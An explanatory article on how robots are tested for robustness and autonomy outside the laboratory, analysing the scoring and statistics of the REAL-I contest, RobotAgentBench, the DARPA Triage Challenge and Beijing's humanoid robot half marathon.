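# How robots are tested for robustness and autonomy outside controlled conditions

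## What robustness and autonomy mean, and why laboratory scores do not settle them

Most robot evaluation happens in laboratories and simulators, where the tester decides what lies on the table, how bright the room is and who may walk past. Robots in warehouses, homes and streets meet conditions that nobody arranged for them, and often a person stands close by to step in when they get stuck. Robustness and autonomy both matter a great deal in these settings. Robustness is how well a robot's performance holds up when conditions differ from those its makers built or trained it for. Autonomy is how much the robot does without human help during a run. A robot can score well in the laboratory while having very little of either.

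### Robots and the programs that run them

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), an overview from Meta's research group, uses a wider definition that includes screen avatars and smart glasses. It also excludes remotely commanded and pre-programmed robots from true AI agents because they lack autonomy and adaptability. That boundary is awkward for testing, because how far a robot acts by itself is often what the test should measure.

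A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings into actions. Today it is usually a trained model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot movements. Developers commonly train such models on demonstrations. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements.

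A policy runs in a loop. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as see, think, act, with each action changing what the robot senses next. If a gripper closes a centimetre too far left, the cup tilts, and the policy has to choose its next action with the cup tilted. A policy trained on demonstrations without such errors may have had no examples of a tilted cup. This is why a model can predict recorded movements accurately and still fail when its own movements change the situation it has to act in.

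### Two properties that come apart

Suppose two robots clear dinner tables. The first works alone every evening in the flat where its makers trained it, but it fails if someone puts a glass bowl among the white plates or moves the table to the window. It is autonomous but not robust. The second can clear any table in any flat because a person in another room steers its arms. The robot and its operator are robust together, but the robot is not autonomous. A tester who counted cleared tables in the first flat would give both robots the same score.

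Gammelli and colleagues distinguish autonomy from automation, using the factory welding robot as an example of automation. Engineers design the robot's surroundings along with the robot itself, so it encounters few surprises. It may run for a long time without anyone touching it, because people did their part in preparing for the run. A count of how often people helped during a run is therefore informative only if the report also describes how much they arranged beforehand.

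Following earlier work by Feng and colleagues, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes an agent's autonomy, or independence from the user, from its capability, or performance on benchmarks. According to the survey, most evaluations of agents' autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks.

Autonomy comes in degrees. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance. In supervised autonomy, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and may give it goals or corrections. In full autonomy, it works without any human direction. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, arranges the field's studies along a similar spectrum. The competition programme of ICRA (2026), the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, included a surgical contest that set the same task, moving pegs, at both ends of this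 spectrum, with one challenge for human operators of the surgical robot and another for programs.

Researchers disagree about how to divide the range between full human control and full autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes six levels, including one where the agent may ask a human to take over and a higher one where it runs continuously but a human can override it. It also lists an older ten-level scale for robots. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on steering ground robots over rough terrain, classes supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation, while *ARC* (2026), a proposed compliance scheme for deployed robots, counts supervised work as the third of six levels of autonomy. Readers therefore learn little about how much people helped a robot from the word "autonomous" in a contest report. A record of interventions is more useful. An intervention is any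 human act during a run that helps the robot, such as a command, a reset or a lift after a fall. *ARC* offers no route to approval for its sixth level, operation with neither supervision nor set limits, on the grounds that the available evidence cannot yet support it.

### Who chooses the conditions

Under controlled conditions, the tester sets everything that might affect the result. Under open conditions, the tester does not fully control factors such as weather, passers-by or an unfamiliar room, and nobody chooses them to make the robot fail. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, a person or program searches for conditions that make the robot fail or act unsafely.

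For the table-clearing robot, a controlled test would use a mock dining room with the same six plates each time. An open test would use twenty volunteers' flats as they are. In an adversarial test, a tester would try glassware, candlelight and oddly worded instructions until the robot fails.

Neither difficulty nor the presence of deliberate changes separates the three. A dark, cluttered flat may be harder for a robot than an adversary who makes little effort. A perturbation is a deliberate, recorded change to the scene, the instruction or the robot, made before or during a run, and a laboratory can apply the same one to every robot on a fixed schedule. Human interference, in which people obstruct, move, distract or damage a robot or its objects, can occur in all three, since a child may grab a plate unprompted and a tester may hire someone to do it.

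Runs in open conditions give an estimate of how often the robot fails in places like the ones it visited. An adversarial search shows that a failure exists and what causes it, but the share of attempts that succeed depends on the searchers' effort and skill, so it doesn't indicate how often the robot would fail in ordinary use. An adversarial search also needs a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and is allowed to change, because an adversary without limits could always make the robot fail, for example by cutting its power.

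### Success rates, progress scores and small samples

The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completed the whole task. A progress score is the share of a task's steps or criteria that the robot met, counted even when the task failed. The two can differ widely. In one task from REAL-I, a robot contest held at ICRA in 2026, a robot had to pick up a bottle, pass it to its other hand and set it on a conveyor belt. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the points as 3 for the grasp, 6 for the handover and 6 for the placement. A robot that dropped the bottle after the handover in every run would earn 9 of 15 points, so its progress score would be 60% and its success rate zero. Another robot that completed six runs in ten and failed to grasp the bottle in the other four would also have a progress score of 60%, but it might be useful in a factory.

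Progress scores are more informative on a hard task, because robots that all fail can still differ in how far they got. The scores also depend on how the organisers allocate the points.

Either score comes from a limited number of runs, and runs on physical robots are slow. Suppose a robot succeeds in 21 of 25. Its observed success rate is 84%, but a second batch of 25 would probably give a different figure. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

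(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.84 and n = 25, this comes to 0.795 ± 0.141, or about 65% to 94%. If the robot's underlying success rate were 65%, 25 runs would yield 16.3 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the 21 observed would lie just under two standard deviations above that average. If the rate were any lower, 21 successes would be too unlikely to accept at this level of confidence. The same reasoning in the other direction gives the upper end.

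That interval is wider than many of the differences that people read into rankings. A rival with 17 successes in 25, four fewer, has an observed rate of 68%, but two equally good robots would differ by at least four successes roughly one time in four. Ten times as many runs at the same observed rate, 210 successes in 250, would narrow the interval to about 79% to 88%, which is part of the appeal of large trials on real robots at many sites. Paired comparison also helps, because the tester runs two systems, or two conditions, one after the other from the same starting state, so an awkwardly placed plate hinders both.

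The formula assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of success, and it applies to yes-or-no outcomes rather than progress scores. More importantly, it accounts only for random variation under the test conditions. Whether the robot completes 25 runs in one flat or 25,000, its chance of success in another flat remains unknown.

### Simulation, real robots and a new hall

REAL-I is useful for seeing how scores change with the setting, because it took teams through three of them. Every team programmed the same model of robot, the two-armed Kuavo humanoid from the Chinese company Leju. In the simulation stage, the robots sorted toys, weighed parcels and sorted parts on a conveyor belt. The second stage used physical robots and three other tasks: turning metal parts face up, the bottle handover, and turning parcels label-up for scanning before moving them on. The final, in Vienna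 in June 2026, repeated those three tasks on site. The stages were worth 20, 30 and 50 points out of 100, all awarded as progress scores.

Wang and colleagues report that lighting, table layout, the robot's configuration and the positions of objects changed between the second stage and the final because the equipment had been moved, although nobody introduced a change on purpose. The final therefore took place in open conditions in a modest sense, but an industrial work cell in a conference hall is still a tidy environment.

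According to Wang and colleagues, the contest also barred teams from collecting or using any datasets beyond those the organisers supplied, including in the final. The organisers' REAL-I competition guide contradicts this account of the final, since it allows teams on site to collect their own data. Even on the stricter account, the ban covered only data for the contest's tasks, and the leading entries started from large models that other companies had already trained on other robot data.

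Wang and colleagues publish results for six teams. Converted into the percentage of points available at each stage, they look like this:

| Team | Simulation | Real robot | On-site final | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-CLEAR | 84 | 67 | 69 | 71.0 |
| RCL-Lab | 78 | 69 | 66 | 69.1 |
| DuanYanWuPing | 85 | 50 | 49 | 56.6 |
| Youth2Real | 94 | 53 | 35 | 52.4 |
| mcg | 93 | 44 | 39 | 51.1 |
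| Deeptouch.ai | 37 | 37 | 62 | 49.1 |

Youth2Real had the best simulation score of the six and the worst score on site. Deeptouch.ai went from last in simulation to third in the final. The average score of the six fell from 78% in simulation to 53% on real robots and stayed at 53% in Vienna.

The fall reflects both the move to real hardware and a change of tasks between the first stage and the second. The near-reversal of the ranking is also partly a selection effect. These six teams have the highest totals, and a team that was weak in simulation could only be among them by doing well later. Including the teams that did badly throughout would make the early and late rankings agree better.

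Competition scores can also rest on few runs. The second stage averaged ten rounds per task, according to the organisers' page *Real Robot Competition*, but the guide for the final allows each submitted model at most three runs per task. Deeptouch.ai earned the final's only full score on a task, for the bottle task. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026), took this as proof of stability because the robot had to repeat the task three times with the objects in new positions. Three successes in three runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 100% for the success rate.

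The difficulty of the tasks is also uncertain. The guide describes an easier and a harder version of each task. The metal parts, for example, lie on a stationary belt in the easier version and a moving belt in the harder one. For the metal parts and the bottle, the points that Wang and colleagues list are those of the easier version, scaled up to the task's full value, and the time limits also match. The final may therefore have counted only the easier versions, though this is an inference from these figures.

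The strongest evidence of fragility comes from NUS-CLEAR, the first-place team, which had trained its second-stage policy on about 1,000 demonstrations per task. In Vienna, with the same robot model, tasks and instructions, that policy did substantially worse than versions the team had trained further on about a hundred demonstrations from the new site. The other two teams that described their methods also retrained for the final. The three teams' final scores therefore measure how well a team can adapt a policy to a new place using some recordings from there. A factory may care about that, but the scores are weaker evidence of how the policy would perform on arrival. The guide provides for an opening round in which each team's second-stage model runs on site unrevised, and scores from that round would measure robustness more directly.

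NUS-CLEAR also ran into a problem in simulation. Some tasks needed only one arm, and the other hung almost still in the demonstrations. When something nudged the idle arm slightly, the policy faced a posture that was rare in its training data, and its commands for the working arm could also go wrong. In some cases the whole robot collapsed. The team responded by removing the idle arm from the policy's inputs and outputs.

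Teams also could not easily tell in advance which version of a policy would do best. They had only a few real-robot trials a day, so NUS-CLEAR chose the version that best predicted the movements in recordings held back from training. Wang and colleagues found this method useful for spotting a policy that had begun to memorise its data, but an imperfect guide to success on the robot. A real parcel can slip halfway through a flip, whereas a recording does not change in response to the policy's movements. The parcel task generally had the lowest scores.

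Rankings also changed between rounds of a second contest at the same conference, run by the robot maker AGIBOT. In the online round's reasoning and action track, the team GreenVLA came first and PrismBot, from the phone company vivo, placed between fifth and tenth (AGIBOT, *Global Showdown*, 2026). In the final, held on physical robots, PrismBot won and GreenVLA came third (AGIBOT, 2026). Both sources are press releases, and chance could explain much of the change in places among strong teams.

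### Handling objects and deciding what to do

REAL-I tests robustness but hardly tests autonomy, because a person chose the job before each run and the robot only had to carry it out. In *RobotAgentBench* (27 October 2026), Mao, Cao and colleagues tried to measure the rest of what a household robot would need. They ran most of their tests in simulation and a smaller set on a physical robot, the two-armed, wheeled AgiBot G1. For the simulated tests, they rebuilt a real home, varied it into 50 layouts, and added a simulated copy of the G1.

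The manipulation score measures progress on 26 household tasks with explicit instructions, such as hanging a cap on a coat rack. For task discovery, the robot gets a description of the situation and the user but no list of jobs. It has to explore and touch the objects that need attention, with a limited number of touches. It does not have to pick anything up, so poor manipulation should lower its score only slightly. Robustness here means progress on six tasks during which a person interferes or the light changes. In one, the coffee machine moves while the robot is pouring beans into it. In four open-ended scenarios, such as preparing dinner or getting ready for guests, the robot must find the jobs, decide their order and do them. Every task and scenario had 30 randomised instances.

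Mao and colleagues tested policies running alone and robots directed by a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent in the table is OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra. All scores are out of 100.

| System | Manipulation | Task discovery | Robustness | Open-ended scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 13.1 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi Robotics-1 (VLA) | 18.1 | 0.5 | 21.6 | 0.4 |
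| InternVLA-A1.5 (VLA) | 11.3 | 0.7 | 44.2 | 1.0 |
| Codex, controlling the robot by code | 32.4 | 35.2 | 27.1 | 8.4 |
| Codex, combining code with InternVLA-A1.5 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 50.8 | 15.4 |

Xiaomi Robotics-1 had the best manipulation score of the eleven policies tested alone, but it found almost no tasks to do without instructions. InternVLA-A1.5 is close to the example of the table-clearing robot that copes with change but still needs a person. It withstood disturbances better than any other policy tested alone, but it scored 1.0 in the open-ended scenarios, where it spent 88% of its time stuck or repeating fruitless movements.

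The coding agents' low open-ended scores have a different cause. These agents were more active in finding tasks and often planned them sensibly, but they made frequent execution errors and kept retrying a single job until time ran out. The best system's drop from 42.5 to 15.4 therefore reflects both poor judgement about what to do and poor handling, accumulated over a longer stretch of work. The task discovery score isolates autonomy better because it depends so little on dexterity.

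The robustness column needs similar care. InternVLA-A1.5 scored four times higher under disturbance than in ordinary manipulation, but the two columns cover different tasks, so the difference does not show that disturbance helped it. To find out how well performance holds up, a tester would have to run the same tasks with and without the disturbance and compare the scores.

Mao and colleagues repeated a matched subset of the tests on the physical robot with three systems. Most scores fell, but the systems ranked the same by average score. When Codex controlled the robot through code, its score fell from 35.8 to 33.0 in manipulation and from 8.7 to 6.0 in the open-ended scenarios. The largest drop in any category was in InternVLA-A1.5's robustness score, from 42.7 in the simulator to 30.0 in the real home.

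## Staged disasters: the DARPA Triage Challenge, 2024 to 2026

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up a contest for robots that could work in a disaster area. In 2015, 23 teams competed for $3.5 million in the final of this DARPA Robotics Challenge at an old racetrack in Pomona, California, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Darpa robotics challenge 2015 winners*, a repost of press coverage from the time. The course had eight tasks, including driving a car, walking over rubble, tripping circuit breakers and turning valves. DARPA degraded the communications between the robots and their operators and banned the safety tethers that catch walking robots in laboratories.

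Team KAIST from South Korea won the $2 million first prize with a walking robot that could also roll on wheels in its knees. *Transforming robot crowned the winner of DARPA's Robotics Challenge*, from thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that it completed all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Many of its rivals fell over at the starting line, fell out of cars or walked into walls. People directed the robots from a distance, so either an operator's mistake or a flaw in a robot's balance could make it fall, and finishing times do not distinguish between the two.

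The DARPA Triage Challenge, with annual events from 2024 to 2026, tested judgement more than agility. Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Teams sent drones and ground robots into a staged disaster to find the injured, assess them from a distance and report to a scoring computer. The robots could not touch anyone or move any rubble. According to *Systems Competition*, DARPA's page on the 2025 event, mobility was not the focus, and the organisers expected widely available outdoor robots to handle the terrain.

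### How a chaotic scene can have correct answers

DARPA's organisers assign a set of injuries to each actor or manikin in advance, so they can mark a robot's report as right or wrong. This isn't possible at a real accident, where nobody knows straight away how many people are hurt or what is wrong with each of them. To stage the disaster, the organisers apply theatrical wounds, known as moulage, and place the casualties among wreckage, smoke and noise.

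Tucker (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, describes a staged 13-vehicle pile-up that the university's team, RoboScout, used as a rehearsal. It had about two dozen victims, some wailing and some staggering. One was a talking manikin called Tammy, with an arm severed above the wrist and a groin wound that spurted blood when a medic cut away the clothes. The people who staged the scene had chosen both wounds, so they could check any report on Tammy against a list.

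Heart and breathing rates need a different method because actors cannot make their pulse follow a script. *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026), by the challenge's programme manager, describes two chest straps, one that senses the heart's electrical activity and one that measures the chest's expansion with each breath. Staff track these readings and each actor's position live, and the scoring system compares the robots' estimates with them. However, a healthy actor playing someone who is bleeding to death may not have that person's racing pulse. The comparison therefore tests whether a robot can measure a pulse from several metres away, but gives little evidence of whether it could use a pulse to recognise blood loss.

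DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) define the correct answer for injuries by visible and audible signs. A severe haemorrhage is blood that oozes, squirts or pools outside the body, or blood on at least four of seven body regions. Signs of respiratory distress include wheezing, gasping in certain postures, and more than 35 breaths a minute. These definitions make the scoring consistent but limit it to what make-up and acting can show. DARPA ran a separate virtual competition for injuries and obstacles that it could not reproduce physically, but ended it after 2024.

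When robots have to find casualties themselves, the scoring computer matches each report to a casualty by position, using zones at least 2 metres in radius. Every report needs a photograph. DARPA caps the number of casualties a team may report and keeps the cap secret, to discourage guessing. DARPA staff wear yellow vests and helmets and stay off the course or in marked zones where possible, so that robots do not report them as victims.

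### 2024: daylight, and autonomy optional

Eleven teams took part in the first event, at Guardian Centers in Perry, Georgia, in September 2024. The three courses were a battlefield, a convoy ambush and an airplane crash. Teams had 20 to 30 minutes on a course and did not have to report where the casualties were, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*. Pamplin lists 9 to 18 casualties per course, all well separated, stationary and visible in good daylight, and says their condition did not change during a run. Each team could use five robots or drones, and autonomy was "not required".

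DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores for every run. DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, came first with run scores of 79, 61 and 106. Coordinated Robotics came second and RoboScout third. According to the 2024 edition of DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a team's final score was the average of its two best runs, so DART finished with 92.5.

That average reflects how well a team does in its better runs. Engineering Dynamics finished sixth of eleven with 31.0, although it scored 62 in one run and zero in the other two. Of the 33 run scores, 13 are zeros. The average of all three runs would be more informative for a rescue service, which cannot discard its worst run. By that measure, DART would have scored 82. The published scores also appear to contain an error, because PRONTO's runs of 0, 56 and 0 should average 28 under the two-best rule, not the listed 30.5.

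### 2025: darkness, smoke and walking casualties

The second event was held in Perry again a year later and had two courses, one with a crashed C-130 transport plane and one with a night ambush. Each had 18 to 30 casualties, some partly hidden and some close together. Injured people walked about, and a casualty's condition could worsen before a robot arrived. The organisers could add dust, fog, smoke, flashing lights, hot spots, and the sounds of gunfire and explosions. Robots now had to report each casualty's latitude and longitude, without the position markers that had helped them in 2024.

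DARPA's accounts differ on how much autonomy it required in 2025. Its event page describes "full autonomy" as a requirement, whereas Pamplin's summary lists autonomy as "preferred" in 2025 and "required" only in 2026. One possible explanation is that the medical assessment had to be automatic while people could still steer the robots. This division is explicit in the 2026 rules but only an inference for 2025.

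In 2025, a team earned 5 points for each correct location. For severe bleeding and respiratory distress, it earned 4 points each if the robot correctly judged whether the casualty had the condition and lost 2 if it did not. Vital signs, wounds and alertness were worth fewer points, and early reports earned bonuses. Teams could gain points by guessing. A team that reported no severe bleeding for any casualty it found would gain points on that item if fewer than two-thirds of them were bleeding severely. To win a prize, though, a team also had to pass thresholds for locating and triaging casualties accurately.

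DARPA published scores for nine teams. The table gives the seven highest totals, with each team's place on each course in brackets:

| Team | Night ambush | C-130 crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 (4th) | 536 (1st) | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 (3rd) | 383 (2nd) | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 (1st) | 267 (4th) | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 (6th) | 321 (3rd) | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 (2nd) | 109 (6th) | 387 |
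| Chiron | 181 (5th) | 176 (5th) | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 110 (7th) | 33 (8th) | 143 |

DART won the event because of its score on the crash course, but came fourth at night. UAS-DTU came sixth on the crash course and missed first place at night by one point. The courses differed in layout and casualties as well as in light, and each total is the sum of just two runs, one on each course, so these results don't establish how well either team's system handled darkness. The leading teams' lower night scores don't measure the effect of darkness either, because a course with 30 casualties offers far more points than one with 18. The organisers would have had to run the same scene by day and by night to isolate that effect.

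DARPA (2025) reported that the event also included the first joint exercise with medics. Battelle says DART was one of four systems chosen to demonstrate the exercise. In 2026, work with medics would decide the grand prize.

### Autonomy and the four gates of the 2026 final

The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a site near College Station, Texas. The rules divided it into two lanes. Lane 1 had four short courses, called gates, that each tested one component of triage. Lane 2 put robots and medics on the same scene.

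On every course, the robots' software had to find, assess and classify casualties without human help. Team members could not mark a suspicious patch on a video image, take a photograph or confirm a diagnosis the software proposed. Any conversation with a casualty also had to be automatic. In RoboScout's rehearsal, for example, a four-legged robot used a language model to ask a casualty to move their arms.

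DARPA tracked remote control separately, by how long it lasted. Drone and robot operators left their controllers on a table, and whenever someone touched the table or anything on it, remote-control time began to accumulate, with a minimum of one second each time. A four-foot boundary around the base station served the same purpose for the supervisor. Because this record measures only duration, ten seconds spent freeing a robot from a doorway might save the whole run but add little to the total. Changing batteries and repairing a robot that had returned to the start did not count.

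DARPA's public summary, *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, says teams had to pass the gates at "full autonomy" to qualify for the lane with medics. Under the rules, this means autonomous operation for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates, so a team could steer for six minutes of a 15-minute run and still qualify.

The gates had the following tasks and scoring, with a $12,500 prize for the winner of each:

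| Gate | Task | Scoring, from 0 to 100 | Minimum for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | Find casualties in 15 minutes | Early finds earn more; false alarms cost points | 60% of casualties found, with autonomous navigation 60% of the time |
| Rapid triage | Sort casualties at known positions into five categories in 5 minutes | Early correct answers earn more; wrong ones cost points | 60% correct |
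| Trauma assessment | Report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | Average accuracy on the three tasks; no credit for speed | 60% of evacuation priorities correct |
| Accurate vitals | Measure heart and breathing rates from a distance | Share correct to within 5 heartbeats or 3 breaths a minute | Both rates correct for three casualties |

The gate for finding and locating casualties was the only one whose prize required autonomous navigation. At the other gates, teams could steer their robots, and teams without a suitable robot could carry the sensors through the course by hand. Teams also knew the casualties' positions in advance, so a team with weak navigation could still show how good its medical software was. *RobotAgentBench* attempts to separate skills in the same way with its task discovery score.

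The penalties at the rapid triage gate fix much of the guessing problem. A wrong category loses half the points a correct one earns, so a random choice among the five loses points on average, and a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. At the trauma gate, a wrong answer on alertness or evacuation priority scores no worse than a missing one, so a team loses nothing by guessing when its sensors give no useful reading.

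### A worked example: finding casualties

The score for finding casualties is

S = 100 × max(0, Σ(Lᵢ − 0.5Kᵢ) / (C × T)),

rounded to a whole number. C is the number of casualties and T the number of five-second intervals in the run, which is 180 for 15 minutes. Lᵢ is the number of casualties found before the end of interval i, and Kᵢ is the number of false alarms raised by then. The sum runs over all 180 intervals. Each casualty thus earns credit for every interval after the robots find it, and each false alarm keeps costing half as much until the run ends.

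Suppose a course has 20 casualties. A team reports eight of them at minute 3, raises two false alarms at minute 6 and reports six more casualties at minute 9. The first eight count for the remaining 144 intervals and add 8 × 144 = 1,152. The next six count for 72 intervals and add 6 × 72 = 432. The false alarms count for 108 intervals and subtract 2 × 0.5 × 108 = 108. The total is 1,476 out of a possible 20 × 180 = 3,600, for a score of 41.

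A slower team reports all 20 casualties at minute 10 with no false alarms. Each counts for 60 intervals, so the sum is 1,200 and the score is 33. The first team wins by eight points although it missed six casualties and sent medics towards two false alarms. Favouring speed may be sensible when a bleeding casualty has five minutes to live, but it is a value judgement built into the score. A service choosing between the two systems would also want to know how many people each one found.

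### Robots and medics on one scene

In the human-machine teaming lane, teams could use up to ten robots and drones, which searched for ten minutes before the medics entered. This delay represented the medics' journey to the scene. The medics then followed the robots' reports on a phone or tablet. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a preset time after which they could no longer recover. If a medic arrived early enough, the casualty counted as treated. Because the measure relies on the medics' GPS positions, it shows whether they reached the right people in time, but not how well they treated them.

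The share of these casualties treated in time made up 20% of the basic score. Speed in locating casualties and speed in triaging them made up 25% each. Setting accurate evacuation priorities and choosing the right casualties for the 4 to 12 seats on the first evacuation vehicles were worth 15% each. A team that operated autonomously for at least 60% of the run received 15 more points, for a maximum score of 115.

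DARPA says the prize for this lane goes to the team with the "most lives saved", but under the formula a team could save fewer people than its rival and still win. If ten casualties would die without treatment, reaching all ten instead of five adds 10 points, while increasing autonomy from 59% to 60% of the run adds 15. Reducing remote control further after passing 60% adds no points.

After the final, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said it had decisively proven the superiority of human-machine teams, according to Herschbach (2026), who covered the event for the University of Maryland. The scoring rules do not support so strong a claim, because they include no runs by medics alone on the same scenes. A paired comparison would send medics in at minute 10 on two runs, one with the robots' reports and one without, and count how many casualties they reached in time.

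### Who won, and by how much

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize and the gate for vital signs. DART won the $500,000 runner-up prize and the other three gates: finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment. UAS-DTU won $300,000 and Guardian Angel won $150,000 for the best overall gate performance among self-funded teams. DARPA's list of winners doesn't include scores, so it doesn't show how close the contests were.

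If the judges applied the rules as written, DART must have found at least 60% of the casualties at the first gate and triaged at least 60% correctly at the second. RoboScout's prize for vital signs implies much less, because a team needed correct heart and breathing rates for only three casualties. A program that reported ordinary resting rates for everyone would occasionally be right by luck.

DART's defeat after three gate wins suggests that strong components do not guarantee the best system, perhaps because a medic also needs the information in a usable form. RoboScout's leader, Derek Paley, credited the team's habit of field testing, which included a mass-casualty simulation at a rescue training site earlier that year. Chance may also explain the result. The gate prizes used the average of two runs, and the semi-finals combined the better of each team's two day runs with the better of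 its two night runs. In the championship, where first place paid a million dollars more than second, the two finalists had one run each, so nobody can tell how much either team's score would have varied on the same course.

### What the staging leaves out

Competitors did not know the layout of the courses or the injuries in advance, but they knew what kinds of scene to expect. The 2026 final used a military compound, a residential area after a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure. DARPA also gave teams training data and ran practice workshops on scenes similar to the coming event. This preparation suits a programme meant to develop technology, but it also lets a policy learn what stage blood looks like and how actors gasp to imitate respiratory distress. A high score would then predict performance in the next staged disaster better than in a real one. Moving the final from Georgia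 to Texas changed the buildings and terrain, but make-up artists, actors and manikins were still used to simulate casualties according to DARPA's definitions.

The actors also cooperated with the robots. In all three years, Pamplin's plan had casualties respond to spoken prompts as far as their simulated injuries allowed. At the vital-signs gate, actors who were able to would keep still for up to 30 seconds if a robot asked. Real survivors may have lost their hearing in an explosion, speak another language or crowd around the first robot that offers help. The walking wounded and the medics made the scene unpredictable, but the rules, unlike those of some later tests, assigned nobody to block or mislead the robots.

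DARPA deliberately included smoke, darkness and noise, but did not try to find the combination that would defeat a particular team. Communications were easier in one respect than in 2015, because DARPA supplied a wireless network for remote control and data. It barred the internet and cloud computing, since disasters often cut them off. Teams had to plan for losing contact inside a building, where a small drone could land in place but could not take off again during that run. The rules excluded extreme temperatures, uncontrolled fire and hazardous materials. The organisers could also delay a run for high wind or significant rain, although one of the final's scenes was the aftermath of a tornado.

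## Races and rescue tasks in Beijing: humanoid robots in public, 2025 and 2026

DARPA could time remote control to the second because each team left its controllers on a table. That is much harder in a 21-kilometre road race with a hundred teams. The organisers of Beijing's half marathon for humanoid robots, which have two legs and a roughly human build, chose a simpler rule for 2026. Teams entered their robots as either autonomous or remotely controlled, and the organisers ranked them all together after multiplying the remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2.

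### From 21 robots to more than 100 teams

The first race took place in April 2025 in Beijing E-Town, a development zone on the city's southeastern outskirts. Smithsonian magazine reported that 6 of the 21 robots finished and that many fell, spun out of control or had their heads come off. Fortune's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), a Bloomberg story from race day, counted four finishers, perhaps because others were still on the course. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, won.

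| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 21 robots | More than 100 teams |
| Share entered as autonomous | Negligible | About 40% |
| Treatment of remote control | No separate category | Time multiplied by 1.2 |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Falls and breakdowns | Most robots failed to finish | Far fewer falls, by reporters' accounts |

李, 陶 and 陈 (2026), who covered the second race for the Chinese newspaper 环球时报, saw far fewer falls than the year before, although some robots lost an arm or froze. One robot broke to pieces in a fall and was carried off on a stretcher, according to CBS News (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's official account, *Who is Winner?* (2026), doesn't give the number of finishers or falls, so it can't be used to compare the completion rate with 2025, when 6 of 21 robots finished.

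The winning time fell by more than two-thirds from 2025 to 2026, but the two winners came from different makers. Lightning, built by the phone company Honor, won in 2026. Tiangong Ultra ran in both years, which allows a closer comparison. It finished the second race in 1 hour and 15 minutes, less than half its earlier time. An engineer credited upgrades to its running control, communications and perception, according to a Xinhua report in The Independent (Uganda) (2026).

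According to the same report, many teams used one of a few standard robots and competed mainly on software. Up to three teams from one organisation could enter the same model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). A strength or flaw in one design could therefore affect several results, so the entries can't all be counted as independent tests of humanoid robots.

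The course followed real city roads, with manhole covers, more than ten types of terrain, slopes of up to 8% and 22 turns, some close to right angles. Barriers or planted strips separated the robots from the 12,000 human runners, and the teams knew the route. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced in advance that the organisers would offer each team help with mapping the course. More than 70 teams joined a full rehearsal a week before the race, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). An autonomous robot therefore had to keep its balance and steer along a road that its makers could study beforehand, which is a much narrower skill than navigating an unfamiliar district.

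### What a multiplier of 1.2 does

The robots started one at a time, 30 seconds apart, and each robot's clock began when it set off. 胡 and 王 (2026), in *跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!*, give the rule for the final result, which can be written as

R = c × t + p,

where t is the net running time, p is any penalty time, and c is 1.0 for an autonomous robot and 1.2 for a remotely controlled one.

A remotely controlled Lightning started first and crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The 1.2 multiplier for remote control raised its time to 57:59, behind the autonomous Lightning that won in 50:26. Even with no penalties, a remotely controlled robot needed a raw time under about 42:02 (50:26 / 1.2) to beat the winner. The robot that crossed the line first would have had to run more than six minutes faster, averaging just over 30 kilometres an hour instead of 26.

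Leaving penalties aside, any multiplier above about 1.044 would have put the autonomous robot ahead, so the title did not depend on the choice of 1.2. The next two places also went to autonomous Honor robots, with times of about 51 and 53 minutes according to WYSU (2026), so a multiplier of about 1.10 would have kept the remotely controlled robot out of the top three.

The autonomous Lightning took 2 minutes and 7 seconds longer than the other Lightning, about 4% of the running time. This doesn't show that autonomy slowed it down, because different teams prepared the two robots and each ran once, so differences in tuning or luck could account for the gap.

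Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told Xinhua that the multiplier was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation, according to the Belt and Road Portal. It was not an estimate of how much an operator helps. European contests for home robots also reduce scores for human help, though in other ways. In Beijing, a robot would receive the same 20% penalty whether a person steered it only around a traffic island or from start to finish, so a remotely controlled team gained nothing in the ranking by automating half the course.

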